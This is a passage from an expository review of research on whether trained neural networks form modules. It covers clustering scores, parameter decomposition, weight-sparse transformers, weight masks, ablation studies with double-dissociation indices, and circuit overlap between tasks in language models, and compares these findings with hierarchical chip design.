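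Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they trained networks on images of two digits side by side. In one task, the two digits always matched and the network had to identify them, so either half of the image was enough. In the other, the digits could differ and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it had to use both halves. After pruning, the share of connection strength leaving a group was 6 percentage points below the shuffled average in the addition task, but only 1 point below it in the matching-digit task. This supports the idea, although nobody checked whether the clusters corresponded to the two halves of the image.

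Filan and colleagues also trained networks on 3,000 images of random noise with random labels, which the networks could only memorize. All 10 networks trained without dropout did so. All 10 were also more clustered than every shuffled version of their weights, by about as much as networks trained on real digits. When there were too many random images to memorize, none were. Clusters therefore seem to arise from learning and not just from running the training software, but they can arise even when the task has no evident subtasks. Similarly, Clune and colleagues found that penalizing connections raised *Q* even in a task that evolution could not divide into left and right.

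Before training, the researchers also set up clusters by randomly assigning neurons to 10 groups, strengthening the weights within each group and weakening the others. After training and pruning, the fully connected networks had an average n-cut of 5.75, compared with 9.20 for the shuffled copies, with no loss of accuracy on the digits. A clear cluster in a trained network may therefore partly reflect the network's initial weights.

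A nested hierarchy should produce clusters at more than one scale. When Filan and colleagues divided pruned networks into four groups, 37 of 40 scored better than all of their shuffled copies, and results for seven and ten groups were similar. None did when divided into only two groups. These results are compatible with nesting, but the tests compared only the scores, so they do not establish that the smaller groups lie inside the larger ones.

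### Enmeshed clusters and a loss that separates them

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, adapted the method to single layers and extended it to language models. Their score, *C*, is the share of squared weight that lies within clusters:

*C* = (sum of *w*² within clusters) / (sum of all *w*²)

If a layer has *k* clusters of equal size and no structure, *C* should be about 1/*k*. An image network divided into two clusters scored 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. For Pythia-70m, a small public language model, the results were mostly indistinguishable from chance:

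| Clusters | Chance (1/*k*) | Pythia-70m | After fine-tuning for clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

Golechha and colleagues call the clusters in trained networks "highly enmeshed". Even the scores of 0.6 may overstate the structure, because the baseline assumes clusters of equal size. If two clusters held 72 and 28 per cent of the neurons on each side of the layer, a layer without structure would score 0.72² + 0.28², or about 0.6. A null model with shuffled weights would have been a safer comparison.

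The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because they applied different standards. Filan and colleagues found that many networks are more clustered than shuffled copies of themselves, usually by a small margin. Golechha and colleagues tested whether the clusters are separate enough to study in isolation, and found that they are not. Most of Filan and colleagues' networks would meet the first standard and fail the second.

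Golechha and colleagues next tried to create separate clusters by rewarding them during training. They divided the neurons into four equal blocks, without regard to function, and trained the network to minimize

*L* = *L*(task) − *λC*

where *λ* sets how much the clusters matter. This worked very well as far as the weights are concerned. Pythia-70m's score for four clusters rose from 0.24 to 0.97 in two passes through the fine-tuning data. In a small transformer that learned a form of addition, the layers became completely separable and the model still solved the task.

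To see whether this made networks easier to interpret, the researchers measured their circuits, which are sub-networks that are enough to perform a particular task. They repeatedly removed connections that did not contribute to recognizing a given class of image and counted what was left. Circuits in the network trained without the clustering term had 61.25 per cent more parameters on average, so clustering made circuits roughly 38 per cent smaller. By the researchers' count, the connections that the term discouraged made up only 0.37 per cent of the network's parameters. Deleting them could not account for the difference, so training must have reorganized the rest of the network too. The researchers measured circuit size only in small image networks because the procedure is slow.

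The clusters did not become more specialized. In the image network, some clusters could recognize one class, such as trucks, on their own, but so could some of the arbitrary blocks in the ordinary network. When Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma, a language model from Google, on chemistry questions, its clusters hardly specialized by type of question, and the clustered model performed worse than the ordinary one. These results agree with Béna and Goodman's finding that two densely wired halves need not specialize. Golechha and colleagues point out that the clusters might specialize at a finer or coarser level than the categories tested.

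Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, also report that rewarding clusters lowers accuracy without producing specialization. Instead of rewarding clusters in the weights, they therefore trained the network to activate just one block of neurons in a layer for each input, and to use all blocks about equally often. Photographs from related classes, such as different breeds of dog, activated the same block about three times as often as expected by chance. Accuracy on 100 classes of photographs stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's.

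Networks with more blocks divided the classes more finely while keeping related classes together. This is one of the clearer signs of a hierarchy, but it is a hierarchy of image categories. It emerges from comparing networks with 4, 8 and 16 blocks, and a block in one network does not contain the blocks of another. The training objective also required blocks to specialize, so the result is weak evidence about networks trained without that objective.

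### Separate computations in a dense graph

The absence of clusters does not prove that a network's computations are mixed. The earlier network that copies *x*₁ and *x*₂ to its two outputs is an example. In the mixed design, where the hidden neurons carry the scaled sum and difference of the inputs, all eight weights have the same absolute value, 1/√2. If the first input, first hidden neuron and first output form one group and the rest form another, half of each group's connection strength leads out of it. The n-cut is therefore 1, the same as for a graph without structure. In the design with separate neurons, the same grouping has an n-cut of 0.

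Yet the two designs compute the same thing, and in both, *x*₁ has no effect on the second output. In the mixed design, the effect of *x*₁ through one hidden neuron cancels its effect through the other. The graph contains only absolute values, so it doesn't show this cancellation. Comparing the graph with shuffled copies doesn't help, because shuffling eight equal strengths changes nothing.

Superposition makes the problem worse, because a network with more features than neurons has to use the same neurons, and often the same weights, for several computations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) mention a theoretical network with 21 neurons per layer and 64 circuits, only one of which is active at a time. Groups of eight circuits start or end at the same neurons. An analyst cannot divide 21 neurons into 64 separate groups. If large language models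 work in a similar way, searching for clusters of neurons will fail even if the models' computations are cleanly separable.

### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition is a way of expressing a network's weights as a sum of simple components. The aim is to find components that the network needs only on certain inputs. Components can share a neuron or even a single weight. A weight of 0.7, for example, might be the sum of 0.5 from one component and 0.2 from another.

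Braun and others introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the method trains a set of components that add up to the original network and uses only the most influential ones for each example. Each component was as large as the whole network, so the method took a lot of computation. A second version from the same year, stochastic parameter decomposition, uses much smaller components and learns which ones are needed for each input. Bushnaq and colleagues developed this into a method they could apply to a small but complete language model.

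They begin by writing each of the network's weight matrices *W* as a sum of subcomponents:

*W* ≈ Σ **u**_c **v**_cᵀ

A subcomponent multiplies the activations **x** by **v**_c to get a single number, then adds that multiple of **u**_c to the matrix's output. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes this as reading one direction and writing another. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows computations in superposition. One more component holds whatever the sum of the subcomponents leaves out, and training keeps it small.

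A separate network then estimates how important each subcomponent is at each position in a text, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential). Training penalizes total importance so that the decomposition uses as few subcomponents as possible for each prediction.

To test these estimates, the researchers weaken or remove the supposedly unimportant subcomponents and check that the model's predictions barely change. They require this for every combination of those subcomponents, not only when all are removed together. Otherwise, two subcomponents that cancel each other could both pass as unimportant, although removing either alone would change the prediction. There are too many combinations to try, so the software samples some at random and searches for others that change the predictions as much as possible.

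An additional penalty discourages subcomponents that are active very often. Several unrelated computations can add up to a single subcomponent, and this penalty encourages the method to separate them.

The network that copies two inputs shows why this can succeed where clustering fails. Its first weight matrix is the sum of two subcomponents. One reads only *x*₁ and writes the direction (1, 1)/√2, and the other reads only *x*₂ and writes (1, −1)/√2. On any example where *x*₂ is 0, removing the second does not change the output, so the decomposition can find the two streams even though every neuron carries both. If both inputs were always active, however, both subcomponents would always be necessary, and the method would have no basis for choosing this division over others.

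### What the decomposition of a language model contains

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, and the decomposition used 9,972. On average, 205 of the 9,972, or 2.1 per cent, were important at any one position in a text.

Many subcomponents respond to recognizable things, such as the word "it" or forms of "to be" and similar verbs. The number of subcomponents in use stayed about the same when the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original. This suggests that the number in use depends on the model and not just on the settings, though it does not show that each subcomponent is a real part of the network.

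The subcomponents often cross the boundaries that engineers designed. Each layer of the model has six attention heads, and in one layer, every subcomponent that determines which words the heads attend to spans more than one head. One pair of these subcomponents makes several heads attend to recent words. An analyst who assumed that each head was a separate part would have divided this computation among several parts.

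The decomposition is far from exact. The model's loss on new text was 2.72 with all subcomponents in use, compared with 2.71 for the original, but rose to 2.94 with only those that had any importance. The original model had reached that level after about 12 per cent of its training, so a good deal of what it learned later is missing. The predictions also changed when a search looked for a harmful combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents to damage. They differed from the original's by 0.83 on a standard measure after 20 steps of searching, and by 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches would be undesirable, but admit that the decomposition has none at 160 steps.

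So far, this work has mainly produced a flat list of parts. Bushnaq and colleagues intend subcomponents to be the building blocks of larger components, which could span several matrices. They provide a method for grouping subcomponents but rarely used it, because they could usually interpret the subcomponents without it. They also traced how subcomponents work together in particular predictions, but this does not show whether some parts contain others. It therefore remains unknown whether the roughly 10,000 subcomponents fit into a few hundred larger units, and those into still larger ones. Similarly, DANA recovers a chip's registers but not the modules that contained them.

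The method also assumes that a network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues say that otherwise nobody could decompose it into separate functional units. The small number of active subcomponents supports this assumption, but only partly, because of the losses in accuracy.

### Transformers trained to be sparse

Another approach is to train a network with few enough connections to follow. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes such an experiment at OpenAI, in which models learned to continue Python programs. After each training step, the software set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained.

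The researchers devised 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two continuations, such as a single or double quotation mark at the end of a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well while everything outside it was fixed at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss. Removing only these circuits from the sparse models severely harmed performance on the tasks.

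The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Near the start of the model, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the copied signal determines the closing mark.

Even this circuit is not a structural module. It uses only nine of the 41 connections between its four main elements and the rest of the network. The other 32 serve other purposes or none, so a program that looks for dense clusters would be unlikely to group these elements. The circuit for tracking nested brackets is even less isolated, with 283 connections between its six main channels and the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues found that in more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over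 several nodes that also served other functions.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. For a model of fixed size, making the weights sparser makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers have not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones.

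These circuits are poor evidence about ordinary networks, because the training method forced the model to use few connections, much as the connection cost did in Clune and colleagues' experiments. A dense model, trained without this restriction, had much larger circuits for the same tasks. It may perform the same steps in a more tangled form or solve the tasks differently.

Gao and colleagues offer some early evidence that sparse and dense models share steps. The bracket circuit averages a signal over all the preceding text, so they predicted that a very long list would weaken the signal and cause mistakes. Very long lists did cause mistakes, and dense models of similar ability made the same ones. This is suggestive, but two models can fail on the same input for different reasons.

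They also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The dense model evidently has directions in its activity that correspond to these signals. The tests don't show that it computes them with the same small circuit, because the sparse model was trained to imitate the dense one and the bridges were trained to translate between them.

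## What happens when parts of a trained network are removed

To test whether one computation in a trained network can fail without disrupting the others, researchers remove part of the network and measure which tasks it then performs worse. They cannot tell this from the network's wiring alone. Before removing anything, they must decide what counts as a part, and the options include single weights, directions in a layer's activity, and whole attention heads.

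### Learning which weights a task needs

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for parts made of individual weights. They argue that a neuron can act as a mere wire that several computations share, while the weights do the computing. Their method starts with a network that has already learned a task. The software freezes its weights and multiplies each weight *w*ᵢ by a mask value *m*ᵢ, which is 1 to keep the weight and 0 to remove it. It then trains the mask on one subtask, minimizing

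*L*(subtask) + *α* Σ *l*ᵢ

where *l*ᵢ is a number that sets the probability of keeping weight *i*, and *α* sets the pressure to remove weights. Each probability starts at 0.9. At the end, the software keeps every weight whose probability is above one half, and these weights form the subnetwork for that subtask. Inverting the mask gives the rest of the network without that subnetwork.

A mask might create a new function instead of finding an existing one, because other researchers had shown that masks can extract fairly good performance even from networks with random weights. Csordás and colleagues therefore masked only half of a network's layers. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case, which suggests that the masked layers were still computing much the same thing. The exception was a very large network, which they suspect had several redundant ways of solving its task.

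### One operation learned twice

According to Csordás and colleagues, a modular network should use different weights for different operations (specialization) and the same weights wherever it performs the same operation (reuse).

To test specialization, the researchers trained networks to add or multiply two numbers, as specified by an extra input, and give the last two digits of the result. The two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When the researchers kept only the addition weights, an ordinary feedforward network tended to go on adding even when the input specified multiplication. An LSTM, which processes its input over several steps and has a memory, tended to give invalid answers, so its two operations were probably more intertwined.

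To test reuse, they trained networks to compute *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The feedforward network received one pair at a time, so a single adder could have computed both sums. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, which would be 1 per cent by guessing.

| Weights kept | Feedforward, *a* + *b* | Feedforward, *c* + *d* | LSTM, *a* + *b* | LSTM, *c* + *d* |
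|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only those for *a* + *b* | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| All except those for *a* + *b* | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |
| Only those for *c* + *d* | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| All except those for *c* + *d* | 92 | 21 | 99 | 2 |

This is a nearly perfect double dissociation, although both parts do the same job, addition, which the networks had learned twice. A synthesis tool, by contrast, tends to share one adder where it can. A flattened chip may still contain two copies of one adder module, but their gates are usually similar enough for a program to match them. Two adders that a network has learned separately need not resemble each other at all.

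The method can detect sharing when it exists. Csordás and colleagues edited a trained network so that both pairs of numbers reached the hidden layers in the same way, and the two masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers. They attribute the lack of reuse to the network having no separate mechanism for moving data around. To send *c* and *d* to the adder for *a* and *b*, it would have to learn weights that move the numbers without changing how it represents them, which seems harder than learning addition again.

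Networks also failed to reuse layers when they learned a series of tasks. Each task scrambled the pixels of handwritten digits in a different way, so a new first layer could have undone the scrambling and left the later layers unchanged. The tasks shared fewer than 20 per cent of the weights until the network began to run out of unused ones.

In another experiment, networks learned to translate short commands of all kinds, such as "jump twice", into moves. The researchers then trained masks on a restricted set of commands in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The remaining subnetworks did badly on commands that combined "jump" with other words. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output layer's weights for the jump move. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks used separate weights for particular combinations rather than a general rule for words such as "twice".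 The evidence for this is less direct than for addition, because even a network with a general rule would need connections linking "jump" to that rule, and the mask could have removed them.

Image networks showed clear specialization. When the researchers removed the weights needed for only one of the ten classes, accuracy fell sharply on that class and hardly changed on the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network misclassified many aeroplanes as birds or ships, which often appear against a similar blue background.

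### Separate parts for the subtasks of one task

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) also used weight masks but reached a more favourable conclusion. They asked whether a network that solves a task with two subtasks has a separate part for each, a property they call structural compositionality. In one of their tasks, the network receives four images, each showing two shapes. In three of the images, one shape is inside the other and touches it, and the network has to pick out the fourth image. It could do this by detecting "inside" and "touching" separately, or by learning the combination as a single pattern.

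The researchers trained a mask for "inside" and tested the subnetwork on two kinds of example. In one, the odd image broke only the "inside" rule, and in the other, only the "touching" rule. If the network has separate parts, the subnetwork should do better on the "inside" examples, and the network with that subnetwork removed should do better on the "touching" examples. If the network learned a single pattern instead, there should be no difference.

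Most results for two image networks and a small language model, BERT-Small, were consistent with separate parts handling separate subtasks, though the separation was often incomplete. The language tasks concerned grammatical agreement, with subtasks such as detecting whether the subject is singular. In an image network that had to combine information about whether shapes touched and how many there were, the researchers found a small, separate part for touching, but number seemed to be spread more widely.

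Lepori and colleagues repeated the procedure on networks with random weights as a control, because masks can extract useful behaviour even from these. Three sets of results, including one from the task with number and touching, did not differ significantly from those of the random networks. The others did, so training had produced separate parts in those cases, but there is no good evidence that it did in the other three. BERT-Small's parts were more reliably separate when it had been pretrained on general text, but pretraining did not help the image networks.

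The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Lepori and colleagues tested specialization, which Csordás and colleagues had also found for addition and multiplication. The negative results of Csordás and colleagues mostly concern reuse. Each of Lepori and colleagues' networks learned one combined task that needed the "inside" subtask in only one place, so there was nowhere else to reuse it. A network may well have a separate part for every subtask and still relearn the same subtask in each new context.

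This would make the network's organization quite unlike a designed hierarchy, in which an engineer writes an adder once and uses it many times. Lepori and colleagues also note that researchers must specify the subtasks in advance, so the method can confirm a proposed division but not find one.

### What a neuron responds to and what depends on it

Lange and colleagues grouped the neurons in a layer using several measures. Some compared what made the neurons active, and others compared how the neurons affected the network's output. Measures of the same kind usually produced similar groups, but the groups produced by the two kinds had little in common. The inputs that activate a neuron are therefore a poor guide to what will fail if it is removed.

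Yang and others (2019) had relied on activity in a study of recurrent networks, whose activity at each step feeds into the next. Saha and colleagues repeated part of this work before testing a different way of removing parts. They trained networks of 256 neurons on 11 tasks taken from neuroscience. In the task called Anti, the network sees a stimulus in some direction and must respond in the opposite direction. In DM1, it sees two stimuli and must report the direction of the stronger one. These two tasks require no common computation. For each neuron, the measure that Yang and others introduced compares how much its activity varies during task A and during task B:

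(*V*_A − *V*_B) / (*V*_A + *V*_B)

The result is 1 if the neuron's activity varies only during task A, −1 if it varies only during task B, and 0 if it varies equally in both. Saha and colleagues count a neuron as specialized if the result is above 0.5 or below −0.5. In networks that used softplus, a smooth non-linear function that keeps rising for large inputs, 74 per cent of neurons were specialized. In networks that used tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, only 30 per cent were. In Qian and colleagues' noise experiments, modules were also much weaker when the neurons' function levelled off.

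Yang and others had concluded that tanh networks lack modular structure. Driscoll and others (2024) suggested that the structure exists but does not line up with individual neurons. Saha and colleagues tested this by removing parts of trained networks.

### Three levels of separation

The method of Saha and colleagues converts a layer's activations **h** into new numbers, **z** = *Q***h**, and divides them into three blocks. One block should serve task A, another should serve task B, and the third contains the rest. At every time step, the software removes a block by setting its numbers to zero and converting the result back into activations before the network continues. Three restrictions on *Q* define three levels of modularity.

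At the level of neurons, *Q* may only reorder the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons. At the level of rotated subspaces, *Q* may also rotate the axes, so each block is a set of directions at right angles to those in the other blocks. The layer in which one task uses the sum of two neurons and another uses their difference is modular at this level. At the level of linear subspaces, *Q* may also stretch and skew the axes, as long as the change is reversible and the stretching stays within a limit. Each level includes the previous one.

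Skewing is necessary when two computations use directions that are not at right angles. Suppose a network represents motion *m* and colour *c* in two neurons, with

*h*₁ = *m* + *c*  and  *h*₂ = *c*

Removing *h*₂ does not remove colour, because *h*₁ still contains it. No rotation can fully separate colour from motion, but the linear map *z*₁ = *h*₁ − *h*₂ and *z*₂ = *h*₂ can, giving *z*₁ = *m* (motion) and *z*₂ = *c* (colour). Setting *z*₂ to zero and converting back gives *h*₁ = *m* and *h*₂ = 0, which removes colour and leaves motion intact.

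To find *Q*, the software trains it together with two simple readouts, one of which must perform task A from the first block alone while the other must perform task B from the second. The removal test then uses new trials. Saha and colleagues summarize its outcome in a double dissociation index:

DDI = max[min(*S*_A, *S*_B) − max(*C*_A, *C*_B), 0]

*S*_A is the fall in accuracy on task A when the software removes block A, and *S*_B is the same for task B and block B. *C*_A and *C*_B are the falls in accuracy on tasks A and B when the software removes the other task's block. The index is positive only if the smaller of *S*_A and *S*_B exceeds the larger of *C*_A and *C*_B.

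Another of their experiments shows how the index works. Ten networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a signal indicating which to report. The table gives average accuracy after removals at the linear level.

| Removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remaining directions | 72.4% | 72.0% |

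The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points, and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6. The index is therefore 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Even a complete double dissociation would score only about 0.37, because each question has two possible answers and a network that has lost all information about motion will still be right half the time. At the levels of neurons and rotated subspaces, the index stayed near zero for every block size the researchers tried.

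### Double dissociations in the multitask networks

The results for Anti and DM1 depended on the neurons' non-linear function:

| Level | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The softplus networks were already modular at the level of neurons. In the tanh networks, removing the neurons that seemed most specialized damaged the other task so much that the index was zero. Searching for better neurons to remove raised the index only to 0.08. Rotation and linear maps produced clear double dissociations in the same networks, which supports the suggestion by Driscoll and others. The tanh networks had subspace modules that no selection of neurons could isolate.

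Every rotation is a linear map, so the best linear score cannot be lower than the best rotated one. The softplus score nevertheless fell from 0.73 with rotations to 0.70 with linear maps, presumably because the software did not find the best linear map. Some of the other scores may be too low for the same reason.

### Whether a flexible map can create modules

A sufficiently flexible map might separate two tasks in any network, in which case the modules would come from the method. Saha and colleagues tested this on the motion and colour networks. They replaced each learned map with 100 random ones that stretched the space by the same amounts but in different directions. They also trained new maps after shuffling the correct answers. The average index was 0.26 for the learned maps, 0.0009 for the random ones and 0.01 for those trained on shuffled answers, so flexibility alone does not explain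 the separation.

The method also failed, as it should have, when DM1 was paired with either of two tasks that share its core computation. One adds a delay between the stimuli, and the other adds distracting stimuli that the network must ignore. Even with the most favourable settings, the index for either pair was never above about 0.05.

None of these controls used an untrained network, whereas those of Lepori and colleagues did. This matters little for the recurrent networks, because an untrained network cannot do the tasks, so removing parts of it cannot lower its accuracy.

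The motion and colour networks also show that methods that don't remove anything can be misleading. Saha and colleagues used regression to find one direction that predicted motion and another that predicted colour, accounting for about 77 and 76 per cent of the variance. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the networks did not depend on either one to make their decisions.

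### Images and sentences

Saha and colleagues applied the same three levels to image and language models. They tried to separate content (what a picture shows) from style (its texture and colours) in image models, and grammar from meaning in language models. In the abstract, they describe the results as dissociations under ablation (removal). But their experiments measured retrieval, and in the discussion they call a behavioural test a natural next step.

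For the image experiment, they combined photographs with the styles of various paintings and trained *Q* to put pictures with the same content close together in one subspace and those with the same style close together in another. They then found each test picture's 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace. The table gives the results for Swin-Base, an image transformer. The style score is the number of same-style neighbours in the style subspace divided by the number in the content subspace. The content score is the number of same-content neighbours in the content subspace divided by the number in the style subspace. A score of 1 means no separation.

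| Level | Style | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotated subspaces | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Linear subspaces | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Most other image models showed the same pattern, but in the ResNet family both scores stayed close to 1. When the researchers assigned the content and style labels at random, the separation disappeared.

The language experiment gave similar results. The researchers scored how much better each subspace was than the other at finding its own kind of match, from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (only the right subspace found matches). For the single nearest match in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, grammar and meaning both scored 0 at the level of neurons. At the linear level, grammar scored 0.95 and meaning scored 0.79.

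These results show that the models represent content and style, or grammar and meaning, in separable directions. They do not show that a model could still recognize objects after losing its style subspace, or judge grammar after losing its meaning subspace. A network can represent something in a direction it hardly depends on, as the directions that predicted motion and colour show. An untrained control would also be useful, because a picture's texture and layout might already be separable in a network with random weights. Until someone removes these subspaces and runs that control, the evidence for functional modules at the linear level comes from small recurrent networks.

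### Two subspaces and a hierarchy

A double dissociation shows that there are two parts at the same level. Saha and colleagues always looked for two functions at a time, and they leave open whether the method extends to more. To find a latent hierarchy, they would have had to divide the motion subspace further and check whether it contained smaller parts with their own subtasks, which they did not do.

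The index would also miss some hierarchies. Suppose a network had one part for comparing two stimuli, used by both DM1 and its delayed version, and a memory part used only by the delayed version, as a designer might well arrange it. Removing the memory part would harm only the delayed task, but removing the comparison part would harm both. No part would be essential to DM1 alone, so the index would be zero. A network that mixed everything together would also score zero, so the near-zero scores for tasks that share a computation could come from either kind of network.

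Removing the remaining directions in the motion and colour networks lowered performance on each task by about 15 percentage points, which hints that the tasks share some machinery. Saha and colleagues conclude that these directions contain or support shared or redundant information, but do not know how it is organized.

Having to name the functions beforehand is another limitation, which also affects weight masks. Hardware analysts know what engineers build, but nobody knows which subtasks a language model uses. Researchers who name the wrong ones may get results as misleading as those of Jonas and Kording's lesions. The tasks in the recurrent networks were safer choices because the researchers had explicitly trained the networks on them.

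### Circuits that several tasks share

Researchers who study language models usually remove larger parts, such as attention heads and blocks of neurons. They can then compare the circuits that different tasks rely on. If a language model worked like a designed hierarchy, related tasks should share more components than unrelated ones.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports an early comparison of this kind in GPT2-Medium. One task was to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something, and the other was to give the colour of one object from a list. The two tasks look different, but about 78 per cent of the attention heads in their circuits were the same, and they carried out largely the same process. The paper presents this as evidence that the model has general-purpose parts.

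Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, question whether overlap is good evidence for this, since two tasks may share a component only because every task needs it. They tested five models on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much each component affected the answer and selected the top 10 per cent. A task's circuit was the set of components selected in at least half of its examples. They then removed each circuit and measured accuracy on all the tasks, first with heads and blocks as the components and then with individual neurons. The table gives the results for one of their two methods of selecting components.

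| Measure | Heads and blocks | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Shared components of two tasks, as a fraction of all components in either circuit | 0.56 | Near 0 for most pairs |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

An overlap of 0.56 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72 per cent of their components. That is not far below the 78 per cent for the two related tasks in GPT2-Medium, even though most of Li and Subramani's pairs were unrelated. The comparison is rough, because the GPT2-Medium figure counts only attention heads. But it suggests that a high overlap doesn't prove a shared procedure unless unrelated tasks overlap much less, so overlap has to be compared with a baseline, just as a clustering score has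 to be compared with a null model.

The last row is the most direct evidence against functional modules at the level of heads and blocks. Removing the addition circuit harmed performance on a task such as science questions about as much as removing that task's own circuit did. One reason may be that the components are too large. In Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them whole blocks of neurons. If different tasks use different directions within a block, as expected with superposition, removing the block will damage them all.

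Removing circuits of individual neurons did much more damage to the circuits' own tasks, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. A set of neurons that changes with every sum is a poor candidate for an addition module. Li and Subramani found much the same in one of the models when they used features instead of neurons. These results do not rule out subspace modules, because nobody searched for directions that separate one task from another.

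Addition was a partial exception. When Li and Subramani removed the heads and blocks found only in the addition circuit, accuracy on addition fell by 95 per cent, compared with 25 per cent on the other tasks. This may indicate a specialized part, but the other tasks had no comparable part, so it is not a double dissociation. The results also depend on how researchers select components. For the same task, Li and Subramani's two selection methods produced circuits that overlapped by only 0.23, less than the overlap between different tasks under one method.

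Newer work suggests that a shared head may not do the same job in every task, so finding shared heads is weak evidence of shared functions. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) studied heads that represent which task a prompt asks for. On average, two styles of prompt for the same task shared 73 per cent of these heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones. When different tasks shared a head, its output often differed. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that either the facts a shared head responds to or the effect of its output on later components may change with the task.

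Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of inferring separate modules from different lists of heads. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examines a model's tendency to reuse material from its prompt. Earlier researchers had found a different set of heads for each kind of relation between words. The new experiments found that these sets share a component that also works for other kinds of relation. The component's effect varies with the kind of relation, but the different kinds do not have separate circuits.

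Tasks may also share components more because their answers take the same form than because they require the same reasoning. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that a task written in symbols and the same kind of task in ordinary language shared some components. Both required a yes-or-no answer, so the experiment could not show whether the shared components handled the evidence or the answer. Csordás and colleagues had similarly found that sharing in much smaller networks depended more on common inputs and outputs than on how similar the operations were.

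A hierarchy also requires small parts to combine into larger ones. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) tested this in a transformer that edits strings of symbols. The researchers used masks to find circuits for ten operations, then combined the circuits with set operations such as union, which keeps every component of either circuit. Some of the combined circuits accounted for the model's behaviour on tasks that neither original circuit covered. This is closer to a nested structure than anything found in the removal experiments on general language models. But the researchers already knew the ten operations and the rules for combining them from the artificial language they used, and they would have no such list for ordinary text.

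## What the comparison loses if networks have no modules

Because engineers build chips from modules, a hardware analyst knows that a compact description of the chip exists. The analyst also knows which parts to expect, such as registers and adders, which narrows the search for them. Nobody has a comparable list for ordinary text. In test designs, the analyst can score results against the source code. The hierarchy also has a top and a bottom, so the analyst can tell when the work is finished.

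Even if trained networks had modules, nobody would have written them down, so interpretability researchers would still have no guarantee that the modules exist and no record of the correct answer. How much they lose of the other help that designed hierarchy gives chip analysts depends on what training produces.

### Whether a compact description exists

The 32-bit adder has 160 gates, but its source code only has to describe one full adder and repeat it 32 times. The code for a whole chip is still long, but it is manageable because an engineer can read one module at a time and needs to know only the inputs and outputs of the others. The code also determines the correct output for every input.

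The closest equivalent for a network is the recipe for making it, which consists of its architecture, training data and training program. Engineers can use the recipe to produce a similar network, but it does not explain what the finished weights compute.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that a large model has a compact explanation. They regard AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through many weak, non-linear connections. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph at once. If a paragraph could explain the model, they argue, engineers could probably replace it with something far smaller. They add that short explanations leave out rare cases, where no simple rule works and where risks often arise.

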